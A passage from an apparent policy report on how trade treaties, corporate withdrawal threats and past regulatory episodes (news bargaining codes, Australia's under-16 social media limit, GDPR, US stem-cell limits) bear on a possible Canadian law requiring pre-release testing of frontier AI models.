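Two general clauses could justify a rule that broke either article. One, borrowed from the World Trade Organization's services treaty, allows measures "necessary" to protect life or health, among other aims, if they do not discriminate unfairly. A country using it must show that no milder measure would have worked. The other lets a country take measures it considers necessary for its own essential security, and is much easier to satisfy because the country largely judges for itself.

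### Handing a model to a government tester

Suppose Parliament required developers to give the Canadian AI Safety Institute 30 days' access to any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP before offering it in Canada. Whether chapter 19 of CUSMA allows this depends mostly on what "access" means.

| What the law demands | Source code and algorithms (19.16) | Location of computers (19.12) |
|---|---|---|
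| Testers question the model over a connection, with its filters on and off | Allowed, since nobody hands over code | Allowed |
| Testers get a copy of the weights on government machines | Disputed | Probably allowed, since the company need not run anything in Canada |
| Testers get the code used to train the model | Barred, unless the test counts as a specific inspection or examination | Allowed |
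| The developer must run the model in a Canadian data centre | Not affected | Barred, unless a general exception applies |

The first version would give Canada most of what Britain's AI Security Institute gets by agreement. Testers can measure how well a model hacks, or look for ways around its safeguards, without seeing its code.

The weights are a harder case because they are numbers, not a program. On a literal reading they are data, which Article 19.16 does not protect. A developer could reply that the weights determine nearly everything the model does and so are effectively the algorithm. No panel has decided the point. The trade association CCIA has asked for a new AI annex to CUSMA that would stop governments from requiring disclosure of AI systems' inner workings, including weights, before a product goes on sale. The request suggests that American industry doubts Article 19.16 clearly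 covers weights.

Washington could also argue that the law discriminates, since every developer above the threshold might be American, just as nearly every company above the tax's thresholds was. Canada would have a better answer than it had for the tax, because computing power has some connection to how dangerous a model might be, whereas a company's worldwide revenue had none to how much it owed Canadians. If that answer failed, the security clause would probably cover tests for hacking and weapons skills, but it would be a poor defence for tests of whether a chatbot flatters its users.

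So the chapter allows a useful version of the duty. But CUSMA did not stop the American tariffs of 2025 and 2026, which Carney says violate it. The treaty's main practical effect on a Canadian bill would be to give American critics legal arguments against any carelessly drafted clause.

Canada will soon have a second treaty of this kind. On 30 October it finished negotiating a digital trade agreement with the EU, whose text is still secret. Geist (2026), in *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects it to follow the EU's agreement with Singapore, which also protects source code from forced disclosure. The Canadian agreement is unlikely to rule out model testing, because the EU's own AI Act lets officials demand access to models and even their source code. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-European Union Digital Trade Agreement* (2026) lists cybersecurity and national security among the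 areas where Canada keeps its ability to regulate.

### Whether the tax is a guide to a safety law

Anyone in Ottawa who wanted to avoid a safety law could use these events to make a strong case. No panel had found that the tax breached CUSMA, yet it lasted only a weekend after Trump objected. The streaming order lasted less than two weeks. Writing a rule instead of a tax doesn't avoid the problem either, since the Americans asked Canada to scrap discoverability even though it would have cost the streaming services little money.

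The case is weaker than it looks because it assumes that giving way brings relief. Canada gave up the tax, most of its retaliatory tariffs and the streaming payments, and the worst American tariffs came afterwards, for reasons that had little to do with those measures. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump was angry that Canada, almost alone with China, had answered his 2025 tariffs with its own. A government that expects tariffs whatever it does has less reason to give up a rule it values. Still, Canada might have fared even worse if it had kept the tax.

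A safety law could cost a developer as much as the tax, but it also differs from the tax in ways that should matter to Washington. If the tax had covered AI services, the hypothetical developer from the first section, with $1.2 billion of sales in the country, would have paid about $36 million a year, the same amount it would lose from one three-month delay there. But the tax moved money from American companies to the Canadian treasury, and any other government could have copied it for the revenue. American administrations of both parties had opposed such taxes since France adopted one in 2019. A testing law raises no revenue, and the American government already tests new models itself under Trump's order of June 2026, though by agreement with the developers. It would be awkward for Greer to call the same tests a trade barrier when Canadians run them.

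He might still object to a law that entitles a foreign government to early access, since in September 2026 the White House asked to see new models before Britain's testers did. South Korea's 2025 tariff deal with Washington did not cover its AI law, but that law's fines are suspended, so the deal is weak evidence of how the Americans would treat a law that is enforced.

A narrow testing law with California's compute threshold looks much easier to defend than the tax was. The annex that CCIA wants is the greater danger, because a future president can cancel a tariff in a day, but Canada could remove a clause from CUSMA only with American and Mexican consent, or by leaving the agreement. Rahimian Bajgiran points out that industry requests have made their way into American policy before. In March 2026 the US Trade Representative's yearly list of trade barriers included Canada's plans for government-controlled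 cloud computing for the first time, in language close to that of a CCIA submission four months earlier.

Canada has no AI law to defend in those talks, so its negotiators could accept the annex without giving up anything already in place. If a testing law were in force, it would be clear what Canada would lose by signing, and its negotiators could refuse to give that law up.

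## News payments and age limits: when companies threaten to leave

Canada dropped its digital tax because the United States threatened tariffs. Companies can also fight a law on their own, by withdrawing the service it covers or threatening to. Australia and Canada have both faced this over laws that make technology companies pay for news. Google threatened to leave and then paid, while Meta dropped news in Canada and has kept it off for more than three years. Australia has since barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts. The companies opposed that law too, but none of the ten platforms that Australia's regulator watches most closely has left because of it.

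### Australia's news code of 2021

Australia's competition regulator had found that news publishers could not bargain with Google and Facebook on equal terms, because the publishers depended on both companies for readers while losing advertising to them. A bill of December 2020, the News Media Bargaining Code, would let the treasurer "designate" a platform, which would then have to negotiate payments with news businesses. If the talks failed, each side would name a figure and an arbitrator would pick one. Since the arbitrator could not choose a figure in between, both sides had a reason to propose a moderate one. Breaking the code could cost a company 10 percent of its Australian turnover.

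On 22 January 2021 Mel Silva, the head of Google in Australia, told a Senate committee that the bill as drafted would leave the company "no real choice but to stop making Google Search available". Prime Minister Scott Morrison replied that he did not respond to threats. Microsoft then endorsed the bill and offered its search engine, Bing, as a replacement. Google handled well over 90 percent of Australian searches and took in about A$5 billion a year in the country, so leaving would have cost it many times what publishers were asking for. Google was more worried that other countries would copy the bill. By mid-February it was signing deals with Australian publishers, including a worldwide one with Rupert Murdoch's News Corp.

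Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February, when it blocked news in Australia. The block also took down pages belonging to health departments, the weather bureau, charities and some emergency services, just as Australia was about to start vaccinating people against covid. Facebook called the extra removals a mistake, but whistleblowers later alleged that they were a negotiating tactic. Five days after the block began, the government announced amendments to the law. The treasurer would have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before designating it, and give it a month's notice. The amendments also required mediation before arbitration. Parliament passed the law on 25 February, and news returned to Facebook the next day.

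Both the government and the platforms could say they had won. Under Australia's news bargaining code, no treasurer has ever designated a platform, and no arbitrator has ever set a price. Yet Google and Facebook signed more than 30 deals, which Rod Sims, who ran the competition regulator at the time, estimated were worth over A$200 million a year. Outsiders can't check that figure because the deals are confidential. The companies paid to avoid designation, so the threat worked only as long as they wanted to keep news on their platforms. In March 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would not renew its deals, reportedly worth about A$70 million a year. The government could have designated Meta, but Meta could then have dropped news again, as it had in Canada.

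### Canada's Online News Act

Canada's Online News Act became law on 22 June 2023. It borrowed the Australian idea of bargaining followed by arbitration but gave ministers less discretion. The Australian code applied only to platforms the treasurer designated, so the government could spare Facebook by not designating it. The Canadian act applied automatically to any platform that met its criteria, unless the CRTC exempted the platform for having paid enough.

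Under draft rules, a company could earn the exemption by paying about 4 percent of the revenue that a formula attributed to Canada. Officials put this at C$172 million a year for Google and C$62 million for Meta. Google said it would remove Canadian news links from search, and had already tested hiding them from a small share of users. On 29 November 2023, three weeks before the act took effect, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a single body that divides it among news organisations. That was well under the estimate, but Google accepted the principle it had opposed. The arrangement runs until 2029, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (howardalaw, 2026).

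Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023. Two weeks later, a wildfire forced about 20,000 people out of Yellowknife, and many of them shared screenshots of news stories because the links no longer worked. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau accused Meta of putting profits ahead of people's safety. The block was still in place in November 2026, as Murray (2026) reports in *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains*.

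The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, measured the effects after a year. Canadian news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Other social networks did not make up for this loss, so total engagement was down 43 percent. About 30 percent of local outlets had stopped posting on social media, and Canadians were seeing roughly 11 million fewer news items a day on Meta's platforms. Canadians still talked about politics there, but with more partisan commentary and less reporting.

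The drop in engagement overstates the loss of readers, since many people go straight to news sites. But some of the lost visits are not replaced. After Facebook blocked Australian news in 2021, visits to Australian news sites from abroad fell by more than a fifth within a day, according to the analytics company Chartbeat.

### Why Meta could leave news so cheaply

Meta said that news made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. If each post earned the same amount and all the time people spent on news disappeared with it, Meta would lose less than 3 percent of its Canadian revenue. The exemption would have cost about 4 percent, though the comparison is rough because the formula only approximated Canadian revenue. The real loss was probably close to zero, because people who came for news looked at something else and Meta showed them advertisements beside that. In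 the first weeks of the block, the data company Similarweb saw no change in how many Canadians used Facebook or how long they stayed.

Google could not drop news as Meta had, even though it had argued in Australia that news accounted for only about 1 percent of searches. People use a search engine because they expect it to find whatever exists. If it cannot find yesterday's election result, they may try a competitor, and some will stay there for their other searches. Meta's users could still use their feeds without news, and most had no other place where all their friends were.

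Public opinion does not explain the difference. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from a union that represents journalists, cites a poll in which 80 percent of Canadians wanted foreign web companies to share revenue with local media. That support did not help Ottawa with Meta. A year into the company's news block, only 22 percent of Canadians knew about it, according to the Observatory.

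Ottawa may be about to make further concessions on the Online News Act. Unifor wrote to protest reports that the government had come close to exempting Meta before trade talks collapsed in August. Under the rumoured deal, howardalaw writes, Meta would restore news and pay nothing for links. It would instead seek to license articles for its AI products from Canadian publishers of its choosing. The story comes from one anonymous official, and the head of a publishers' association doubts it. Meta does want an exemption, though, and its Canadian policy director expects trade talks to settle the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, sees that statement as a pressure tactic. Smith (2025) reported in *What Trump wants from Canada* that the American trade representative had already named the act among the laws Canada must change to keep CUSMA.

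Public money is already replacing the payments Ottawa hoped to collect from the companies. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, counts about C$1.5 billion for culture and news in the 2026 budget, including half a billion dollars in tax credits for journalists' wages. If Meta gets its exemption for nothing, Google will have a good argument for paying less in 2029.

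Australia took the opposite course and wrote a law that companies cannot avoid by dropping news. Its News Bargaining Incentive, which passed on 20 August 2026, charges large search and social media companies 2.5 percent of their local advertising revenue if that revenue exceeds A$250 million. They owe the charge "whether or not they host a single news story", according to *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026). Companies can cancel the charge by signing deals with at least eight news businesses. A deal with a large publisher counts for 150 percent of its value against the charge, and a deal with a smaller publisher counts for 200 percent.

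For a platform with A$1 billion of local advertising, the levy is A$25 million. Deals with large publishers worth A$16.7 million would cancel it, as would A$12.5 million of deals with smaller ones, so paying publishers is cheaper than paying the state. No single deal can cover more than a quarter of the levy. To avoid paying either, Meta would have to stop selling advertising in Australia, and it has no interest in doing that over a 2.5 percent levy.

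This design replaces the risk of withdrawal with a higher risk of retaliation, because it resembles Canada's digital services tax. It also may not cover the services people will use to get their news. It excludes AI platforms, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026), even though chatbots increasingly answer questions that once sent readers to a newspaper's site.

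### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, social media companies have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep Australians under 16 from having accounts. Neither children nor parents face penalties (CADE Project's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*). A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million (US$34.5 million), about as much as Meta's worldwide revenue in an hour and a half.

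Companies can't threaten to drop the users covered by Australia's age limit, because the law requires them to shut out everyone under 16. They could only threaten to leave Australia entirely and lose their adult users, who are worth far more to advertisers than 14-year-olds. The companies stayed, and the dispute shifted to how hard they would look for underage users.

eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by the Australian online safety regulator, says that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts, some long unused. Meta's own count has since reached 1,536,000, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), about double what it reported in August. Either Meta is looking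 harder or children keep opening new accounts, and probably both.

Counts of removed accounts are a poor measure of how many children still use the platforms. A study for the regulator follows more than 4,000 children and family members. Three months after the law began, the share of under-16s with an account had fallen by about a fifth, from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, according to eSafety. The share using social media at all, with or without an account, fell from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. The law does not stop a child from watching videos without logging in. An earlier survey of 898 parents found a larger drop in accounts, from 49.7 to 31.3 percent, but parents may know less about this than their children do. The later study found that parents of girls and of 10-to-12-year-olds had become less aware of their children's use since the law began.

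Children have kept their accounts more because companies are lax about checking ages than because teenagers are clever at evading the checks. Two thirds of parents whose child had kept an account said the platform had not yet asked the child to prove their age. eSafety also found that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

*Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (McGuirk, 2026) cites a June study in which 85 percent of a group of 12-to-17-year-olds were still using restricted platforms. That looks even worse for the law, but the age range includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who are allowed to use them.

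By March the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and it hoped to decide on action by mid-year. To win in court it must prove that a company failed to take reasonable steps, which means showing what else the company could have done and at what cost. In June the government proposed doubling the maximum fine and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). By October the regulator was using new powers to prepare a case over the five services but had not filed one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). Meta says that it complies and that app stores or operating systems should check ages once for everyone.

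Companies failed to stop the law by threatening to leave, but a court could still overturn it. In early November the High Court heard challenges from Reddit and a group called the Digital Freedom Project. Both argue that the law restricts political communication, which the Australian constitution implicitly protects. Reddit's lawyer called the ban "ill thought out", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026).

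The American reaction to Australia's age limit has been milder than the reaction to news and streaming laws. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Australia's online safety commissioner to testify about what he saw as censorship of Americans, but he mainly objected to orders to remove content. Geist notes that the United States has opposed age checks in Britain. As far as is publicly known, Washington has not tied any tariff to the Australian age limit.

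The age limit is also hard for American politicians to attack. A YouGov poll shortly before it passed found 77 percent of Australians in favour, and many American parents share the worries behind it. In August 2026 Meta restricted teenagers' use of its platforms in the United States as part of a legal settlement. Australian officials said this showed that companies had the tools to do this all along (Reuters' *Meta settlement opens new front in global fight over social media harm* (2026)). Canada's Bill C-34 contains a similar limit.

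### AI products that countries have already lost

In the best-known order against an AI product, Italy's data protection authority announced on 31 March 2023 that OpenAI must stop processing Italians' personal data through ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's data and did not tell users what it collected or check whether they were old enough. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT without processing data, so it closed the service to users in Italy. Two weeks later the authority published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and an age question at sign-up. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

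The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the order as a natural experiment, comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, where developers share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block. It then recovered, while their use of tools that disguise their location rose. The loss was therefore brief, at least for people who knew how to get around the block. Companies now build models into their own products, and they can't rely on these tools because doing so would usually break their supplier's terms.

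OpenAI had good reasons to settle quickly. The changes were cheap, and none of them touched the model. Italy was also enforcing an EU-wide law, and other European authorities had begun asking the same questions, so OpenAI risked losing business across the European market, of which Italy was only a small part.

Countries outside the EU have also won changes. South Korea's privacy regulator stopped new downloads of the chatbot app of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in February 2025. The app returned in late April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real women, and lifted the blocks within weeks after Elon Musk's X promised safeguards. In each case the company wanted to return, and a filter or a new policy was enough to satisfy the regulator.

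Companies have also held products back on their own initiative. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but left out Canada, which got it only in February 2024. The dispute over the Online News Act was at its height for much of that time, and many Canadians suspected a connection. Google spoke only of working with regulators. Anthropic opened Claude to the American and British public in July 2023 and to Canadians eleven months later. Canada had no AI law then, so a country can wait for a model without having regulated it. (Developers have delayed products in the EU too, with more explicit references to its laws.)

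### What a developer would lose by withholding its newest model

A frontier developer can withhold its newest model from one country while still selling its older ones there. It can do this because it knows where its customers are billed and where they connect from. In this respect, a new model is more like news on Facebook than like Google's search engine.

| | Google and news links | Meta and news posts | Platforms and under-16s | A developer and its newest model |
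|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company loses by dropping it | Users' trust that search finds everything | Almost nothing | Young users | Customers who move to a rival |
| Can the company drop it alone? | Yes, but search gets worse | Yes | Yes, and the law requires it | Yes |
| What users can turn to | Other search engines | Other posts, or news sites directly | Unlisted apps, or a false age | Rivals' models, older models, open-weight models |
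| Outcome | Google paid | Meta dropped news in Canada | Platforms stayed but left many accounts open | Few precedents |

A frontier developer differs from Meta because few people pay for Facebook to read the news, whereas many customers pay a developer for having the best model. The invented developer from the first section makes a profit of $360 million a year in a mid-sized country, where a law would cost it $50 million a year to follow. If it withholds its newest model, some customers will accept the older one and others will leave. Withholding costs more than complying once the developer loses more than about 14 percent of its profit there (50 divided by 360).

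Whether a developer loses that much depends mostly on its rivals. If OpenAI complies and Anthropic does not, companies that use AI to write software can switch to OpenAI within days, and it looks easy for Anthropic to lose 14 percent. If every developer withholds its models, customers have only older or open-weight ones, and each developer may keep nearly all of its income. Developers therefore have a reason to withdraw together. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to boycott a country, but three or four companies reading the same law can each decide to withdraw without talking to one another. A government can make this less likely by settling terms with one developer first. In Australia, Facebook was alone in refusing to pay publishers once Google had said it would.

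A developer might also withdraw at a loss to discourage other countries from passing similar laws. Leaving the invented country costs it $360 million a year. If ten similar countries would otherwise copy the law, and each copy costs the developer $50 million, preventing them saves $500 million. Meta's Canadian block probably helped it in this way, because it made the 2024 threat against Australia believable. If the countries accept the same safety report, ten copies cost little more than one, so preventing them saves much less. A country that recognises foreign paperwork therefore gives a developer less reason to withdraw as a warning to others.

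If AI companies withdrew their models from a country, users would lose more than Canadians did when Meta blocked news on Facebook, and they would have fewer alternatives. Canadians could still visit newspapers' websites, but a hospital that wants the best model for finding vulnerabilities in its software has to buy it from the model's developer. Criminals abroad may already have that model. Ministers would also be directly affected because their own departments buy the same models, whereas Canada's government managed without news on Facebook.

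Who gets the blame depends on what people notice. Facebook suffered for its Australian news block because it also blocked health pages during a pandemic. Its Canadian block was more closely limited to news, and most people never noticed it. Withholding a new model is easier than withdrawing a service people already use, as the muted reaction to Bard's delayed release in Canada suggests. The developer would presumably blame the law, and local start-ups would repeat this to ministers. A government could respond best if people immediately understood the law's purpose. Checking whether a model can hack a hospital is easier to defend in public than making companies pay newspaper owners.

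Whether withdrawal defeats a law also depends on the law's purpose. A payment law raises no money from a company that leaves. A law that requires testing before a model is sold still achieves part of its purpose if the developer keeps the model off the market, because people at home aren't using an untested model. But the testers haven't examined it either, and it may still do harm from abroad.

A government that also wants the tests could copy Australia's levy and require them of any developer that sells AI services in the country, whether or not the model being tested is sold there. Withholding one model would then no longer avoid the requirement, and the hypothetical developer would have to give up its whole $360 million to avoid a $50 million duty. But such a law would cover products that nobody in the country can buy. Britain's order to Apple provoked Washington partly because it applied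 to users abroad, and this law could easily provoke Washington too.

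## Investment after Europe's data protection law and scientists after American stem cell limits

When Meta stopped carrying news in Canada, both the decision and the reason were obvious, but relocation is harder to see. An investor who passes over a start-up in Berlin doesn't announce that a law put her off, and a scientist who moves to Boston may have gone for the salary. Claims that strict rules drive away money and talent therefore need statistical evidence, and the best of it comes from the EU's privacy law and American limits on stem cell funding, neither of which concerns frontier AI. Both did measurable damage, part of which faded within a few years.

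### Venture deals before and after May 2018

The EU adopted its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016, and national authorities began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use people's data. They must let people see, correct and erase it, and they risk fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that serve customers there, so a start-up cannot avoid it by moving abroad unless it gives up those customers. Investors can avoid it more easily, by backing start-ups that have never had European customers.

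*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares funding for technology start-ups in 24 European countries, including Britain, which also applied the law, with funding in the American states between July 2017 and September 2018. After enforcement began, the weekly number of European deals was 17.6 percent lower than expected from the American trend.

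That figure comes from a method called *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change in a group the rule doesn't bind and assumes the other group would have changed in the same proportion without the rule. A plain comparison of Europe before and after the law would mix the law's effect with everything else that changed in 2018. In an invented example, American start-ups closed 200 deals a week before the law and 220 after it, a rise of 10 percent, while European start-ups went from 100 to 90. Without the law, European deals should have risen to 110, so the estimated effect is a fall of 18 percent, from 110 to 90, although the visible drop was only 10 percent.

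The real calculation covers 75 countries and states over 67 weeks. It allows for each place's usual level of activity, changes that affected every place in the same week, and local economic conditions such as unemployment. The coefficient for Europe after the law is −0.194 on a logarithmic scale. Since e^−0.194 is about 0.824, Europe had about 82.4 percent of the deals it would otherwise have had.

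All this assumes that Europe would have followed the American trend without the law. Jia and colleagues found no sign that the number of deals had been diverging before the law took effect. That check can't rule out another shock that hit only Europe in mid-2018. Britain, for example, was negotiating its exit from the EU at the time.

The figure also doesn't show where the money went. Suppose ten deals a week move from Europe to the United States, so that Europe falls from 100 to 90 and the United States rises from 200 to 210. Because American deals rose 5 percent, the method compares Europe's 90 deals with an expected 105 and gives a loss of 14 percent. That overstates the actual loss of 10 percent because it partly counts the moved deals twice. If investors are only waiting to see how the law works, Europe falls to 90, the United States stays at 200, and the estimated loss is 10 percent,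 but some of those deals will happen later. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell these cases apart with only four months of data after the law took effect. Their estimate of the jobs lost in young European firms ranged from about 3,600 to 39,000.

In the later *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) had more data, following deals to the end of 2019, and estimated the drop at 26.1 percent relative to the United States. They found a similarly large drop when they instead compared Europe with the rest of the world, a group that included Canada, Israel, Japan and South Korea. If most of the lost investment had gone to American start-ups, the second comparison should have shown a smaller drop, so a shift of investment to the United States probably doesn't explain all of it.

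Investors also had two years' notice. The journal version of the research, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, reports much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its enforcement in 2018 than afterwards. Investors may have ignored the law until it was enforced. They may also have been unable to judge its effects, because the large platforms that many start-ups depend on announced how they would comply only in the last weeks before enforcement.

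### Who pulled back, and for how long

The most recent study is the most useful for a mid-sized country that depends on American investors. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) analysed about 98,000 deals from 2014 to 2019 and separated them by who led them. European deals with an American lead investor fell by 20.6 percent in number and 13 percent in value. Deals that Europeans led fell by 13 percent in number and 4.5 percent in value, but the evidence for these falls is statistically weak. The fall in deals with American participation came to about $1.58 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what such deals had brought in.

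The drop also shrank, from 26 percent in the first ten months to about 15 percent by the end of 2019. Some of the early loss was therefore delay or adjustment, but more than half remained 19 months after enforcement began. Nobody can follow the drop much further, because the pandemic then disrupted investment everywhere.

American investors adapted partly by joining deals led by European investors, who knew the regulators and could judge whether a start-up complied. This suggests many Americans were willing to invest under the law but didn't trust their own reading of it. Investment fell more sharply for start-ups that rely on data and for those raising money for the first time.

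Jia and colleagues suggest that promising start-ups may relocate outside Europe for better funding, but they didn't measure this. Their data show investors choosing different companies, and no study of this kind counts founders who moved.

### The apps that disappeared

A second line of research on the GDPR found larger effects. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the apps left the store around the time the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2 percent. New apps that went on to become popular declined nearly as much as those that didn't, since developers can't tell in advance which will succeed. Using a model of what users gain from choice, they estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would fall by 32 percent in the long run.

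Difference-in-differences was hardly possible here because the GDPR binds any app with European users, which left few unaffected apps for comparison. Janßen and colleagues had to rely mostly on timing. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google had begun its first large purge of outdated apps in the same period, which could also explain the timing. The number of apps in Google's store had already dropped by more than 116,000 in a single day about eight weeks before enforcement. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before the law. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of revenue in Google's store.

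The Oxford objection is strong against the claim that the law drove existing apps out of the store, but weaker against the claim that it kept new ones from launching. New apps fell by half, and a stricter review process might explain some of that fall but probably not all of it. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had built. These answers may understate the effect because they come only from developers still in business, but they still make it unlikely that the law alone removed a third of the store's apps.

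Apps abandoned because of the GDPR are also a different kind of loss from relocation. Moving would not have helped a developer who gave up, whether in Toronto or Munich. The smallest developers were the most likely to give up, since a fixed compliance cost is hardest to cover with a product that earns little.

### Stem cell scientists after August 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can grow into almost any tissue, but scientists obtain them by destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could support research only on cell lines that already existed. Many of those lines were contaminated with mouse cells and of little medical use. States and private donors could still pay for work on new lines, but a laboratory that also had federal money had to do that work in separate premises.

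People expected a brain drain, and there were signs of one. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist in San Francisco, moved to Cambridge in England that year. Aaron Levine, a public policy researcher, surveyed scientists. According to BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating*, one of his studies found that American stem cell scientists were much more likely than colleagues in less contentious fields to have received job offers, especially from abroad. Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* drew on two surveys and found relatively high mobility among stem cell scientists, above all in American states with restrictive policies. The scientists strongly preferred states with permissive policies.

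An offer does not show that a scientist moved, and a preference for a country is even weaker evidence of a move. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, another of Levine's studies, found that permissive rules helped predict which countries scientists preferred. But China, which was investing heavily in the field, appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora.

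Changes in the research itself are better documented. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) uses a difference-in-differences design. It counts how many later papers from inside and outside the United States cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells each year. It does the same for founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that scientists also pioneered in 1998 and that the Bush policy didn't touch. The comparison allows for the general spread of science to other countries, which was reducing the American share in every field.

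| Period | American stem cell papers, against the level the comparison predicts |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

The recovery began before much new state money had arrived. Harvard set up its own stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 the institute had about $50 million from donors. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only in part. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped only in 2001. Scientists with rich universities or foreign colleagues found a way around the rule, while others did less of the research.

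This design counts papers, so it can't measure how many scientists left. But it shows that work can cross a border while the people who do it stay put, a form of leakage that a count of emigrants would miss. The same can happen in AI, where a researcher in Montreal can run experiments on computers in Texas. The stem cell policy had these effects without taking away any existing grants. In 2001 it opened US federal funding to research on human embryonic stem cells for the first time, though on narrower terms than many scientists had hoped for. Even so, scientists with the best alternatives needed about three years to recover.

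### Factories and pollution rules

Economists have studied environmental law for much longer, and the fear there is that factories will move to countries with laxer pollution limits. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed that research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). They found that countries that act first can lose some trade, jobs, factories and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. These losses are small compared with ordinary changes in trade and production. For most industries, pollution control is a minor part of total costs and matters less than wages, transport or closeness to customers.

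The effects of regulation are easier to find within one country, where a firm can move without changing its language, currency or customers. Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that had to tighten air pollution rules with counties that didn't. Over 15 years, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Here too, part of the relative loss is double counting, because a job that moves from a strict county to a lax one counts as a loss in the first and a gain in the second.

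A frontier laboratory is more like Greenstone's factories than like most firms in the international studies, because it can hire its next team in another country without closing anything, and its staff mostly work in English already. But regulation makes up a small part of its spending, as it does for an ordinary manufacturer.

### Where AI money and researchers already go

Knowing how large the investment gap is without a safety law helps in judging what such a law would do. In 2024, Canada, Britain and South Korea had no law on frontier AI in force. The investment figures below come from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, and the shares are calculated from each country's national income.

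| | Private AI investment, 2024 | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $109.1 billion | 0.37% |
| Britain | $4.5 billion | 0.12% |
| Canada | $2.9 billion | 0.13% |
| South Korea | $1.3 billion | 0.07% |

Relative to the size of its economy, the United States attracted about three times as much AI investment as Britain or Canada and five times as much as South Korea. Canada's total grew by some 80 percent, from about $1.6 billion the year before, while its AI bill was still in committee. The threat of regulation clearly didn't stop investors from coming, though a few large deals can produce a jump of that size, and the bill may have held back others.

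AI researchers were leaving Canada years before its government proposed to regulate AI. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built the image recognition program that set off the present boom in AI. Google bought their three-person company the next year, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. Canada's government published its first AI strategy in 2017, largely to keep such people at home, and introduced its first AI bill in 2022.

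*Reversing the Brain Drain* (Spicer, Olmstead and Goodman, 2018) provides a broader measure, using online profiles to trace 3,162 recent science and engineering graduates of three leading Canadian universities. A quarter worked outside Canada, including two thirds of the software engineers. Few of them were AI researchers, but they had the skills that AI companies hire. South Korea also had a net loss of 0.36 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2024, by Stanford's count based on LinkedIn profiles, while the United States had a net gain of 1.07.

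Researchers and companies also move to Canada. Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the design behind today's language models while at Google, returned to Toronto and co-founded Cohere, Canada's best-known AI developer. Google opened a laboratory in the city because Hinton and the researchers around him were there. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for many skilled workers, and Canada soon set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit researchers from abroad. A fee of that size probably affects where more people choose to work than a duty to write safety reports does.

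### What a safety duty would add

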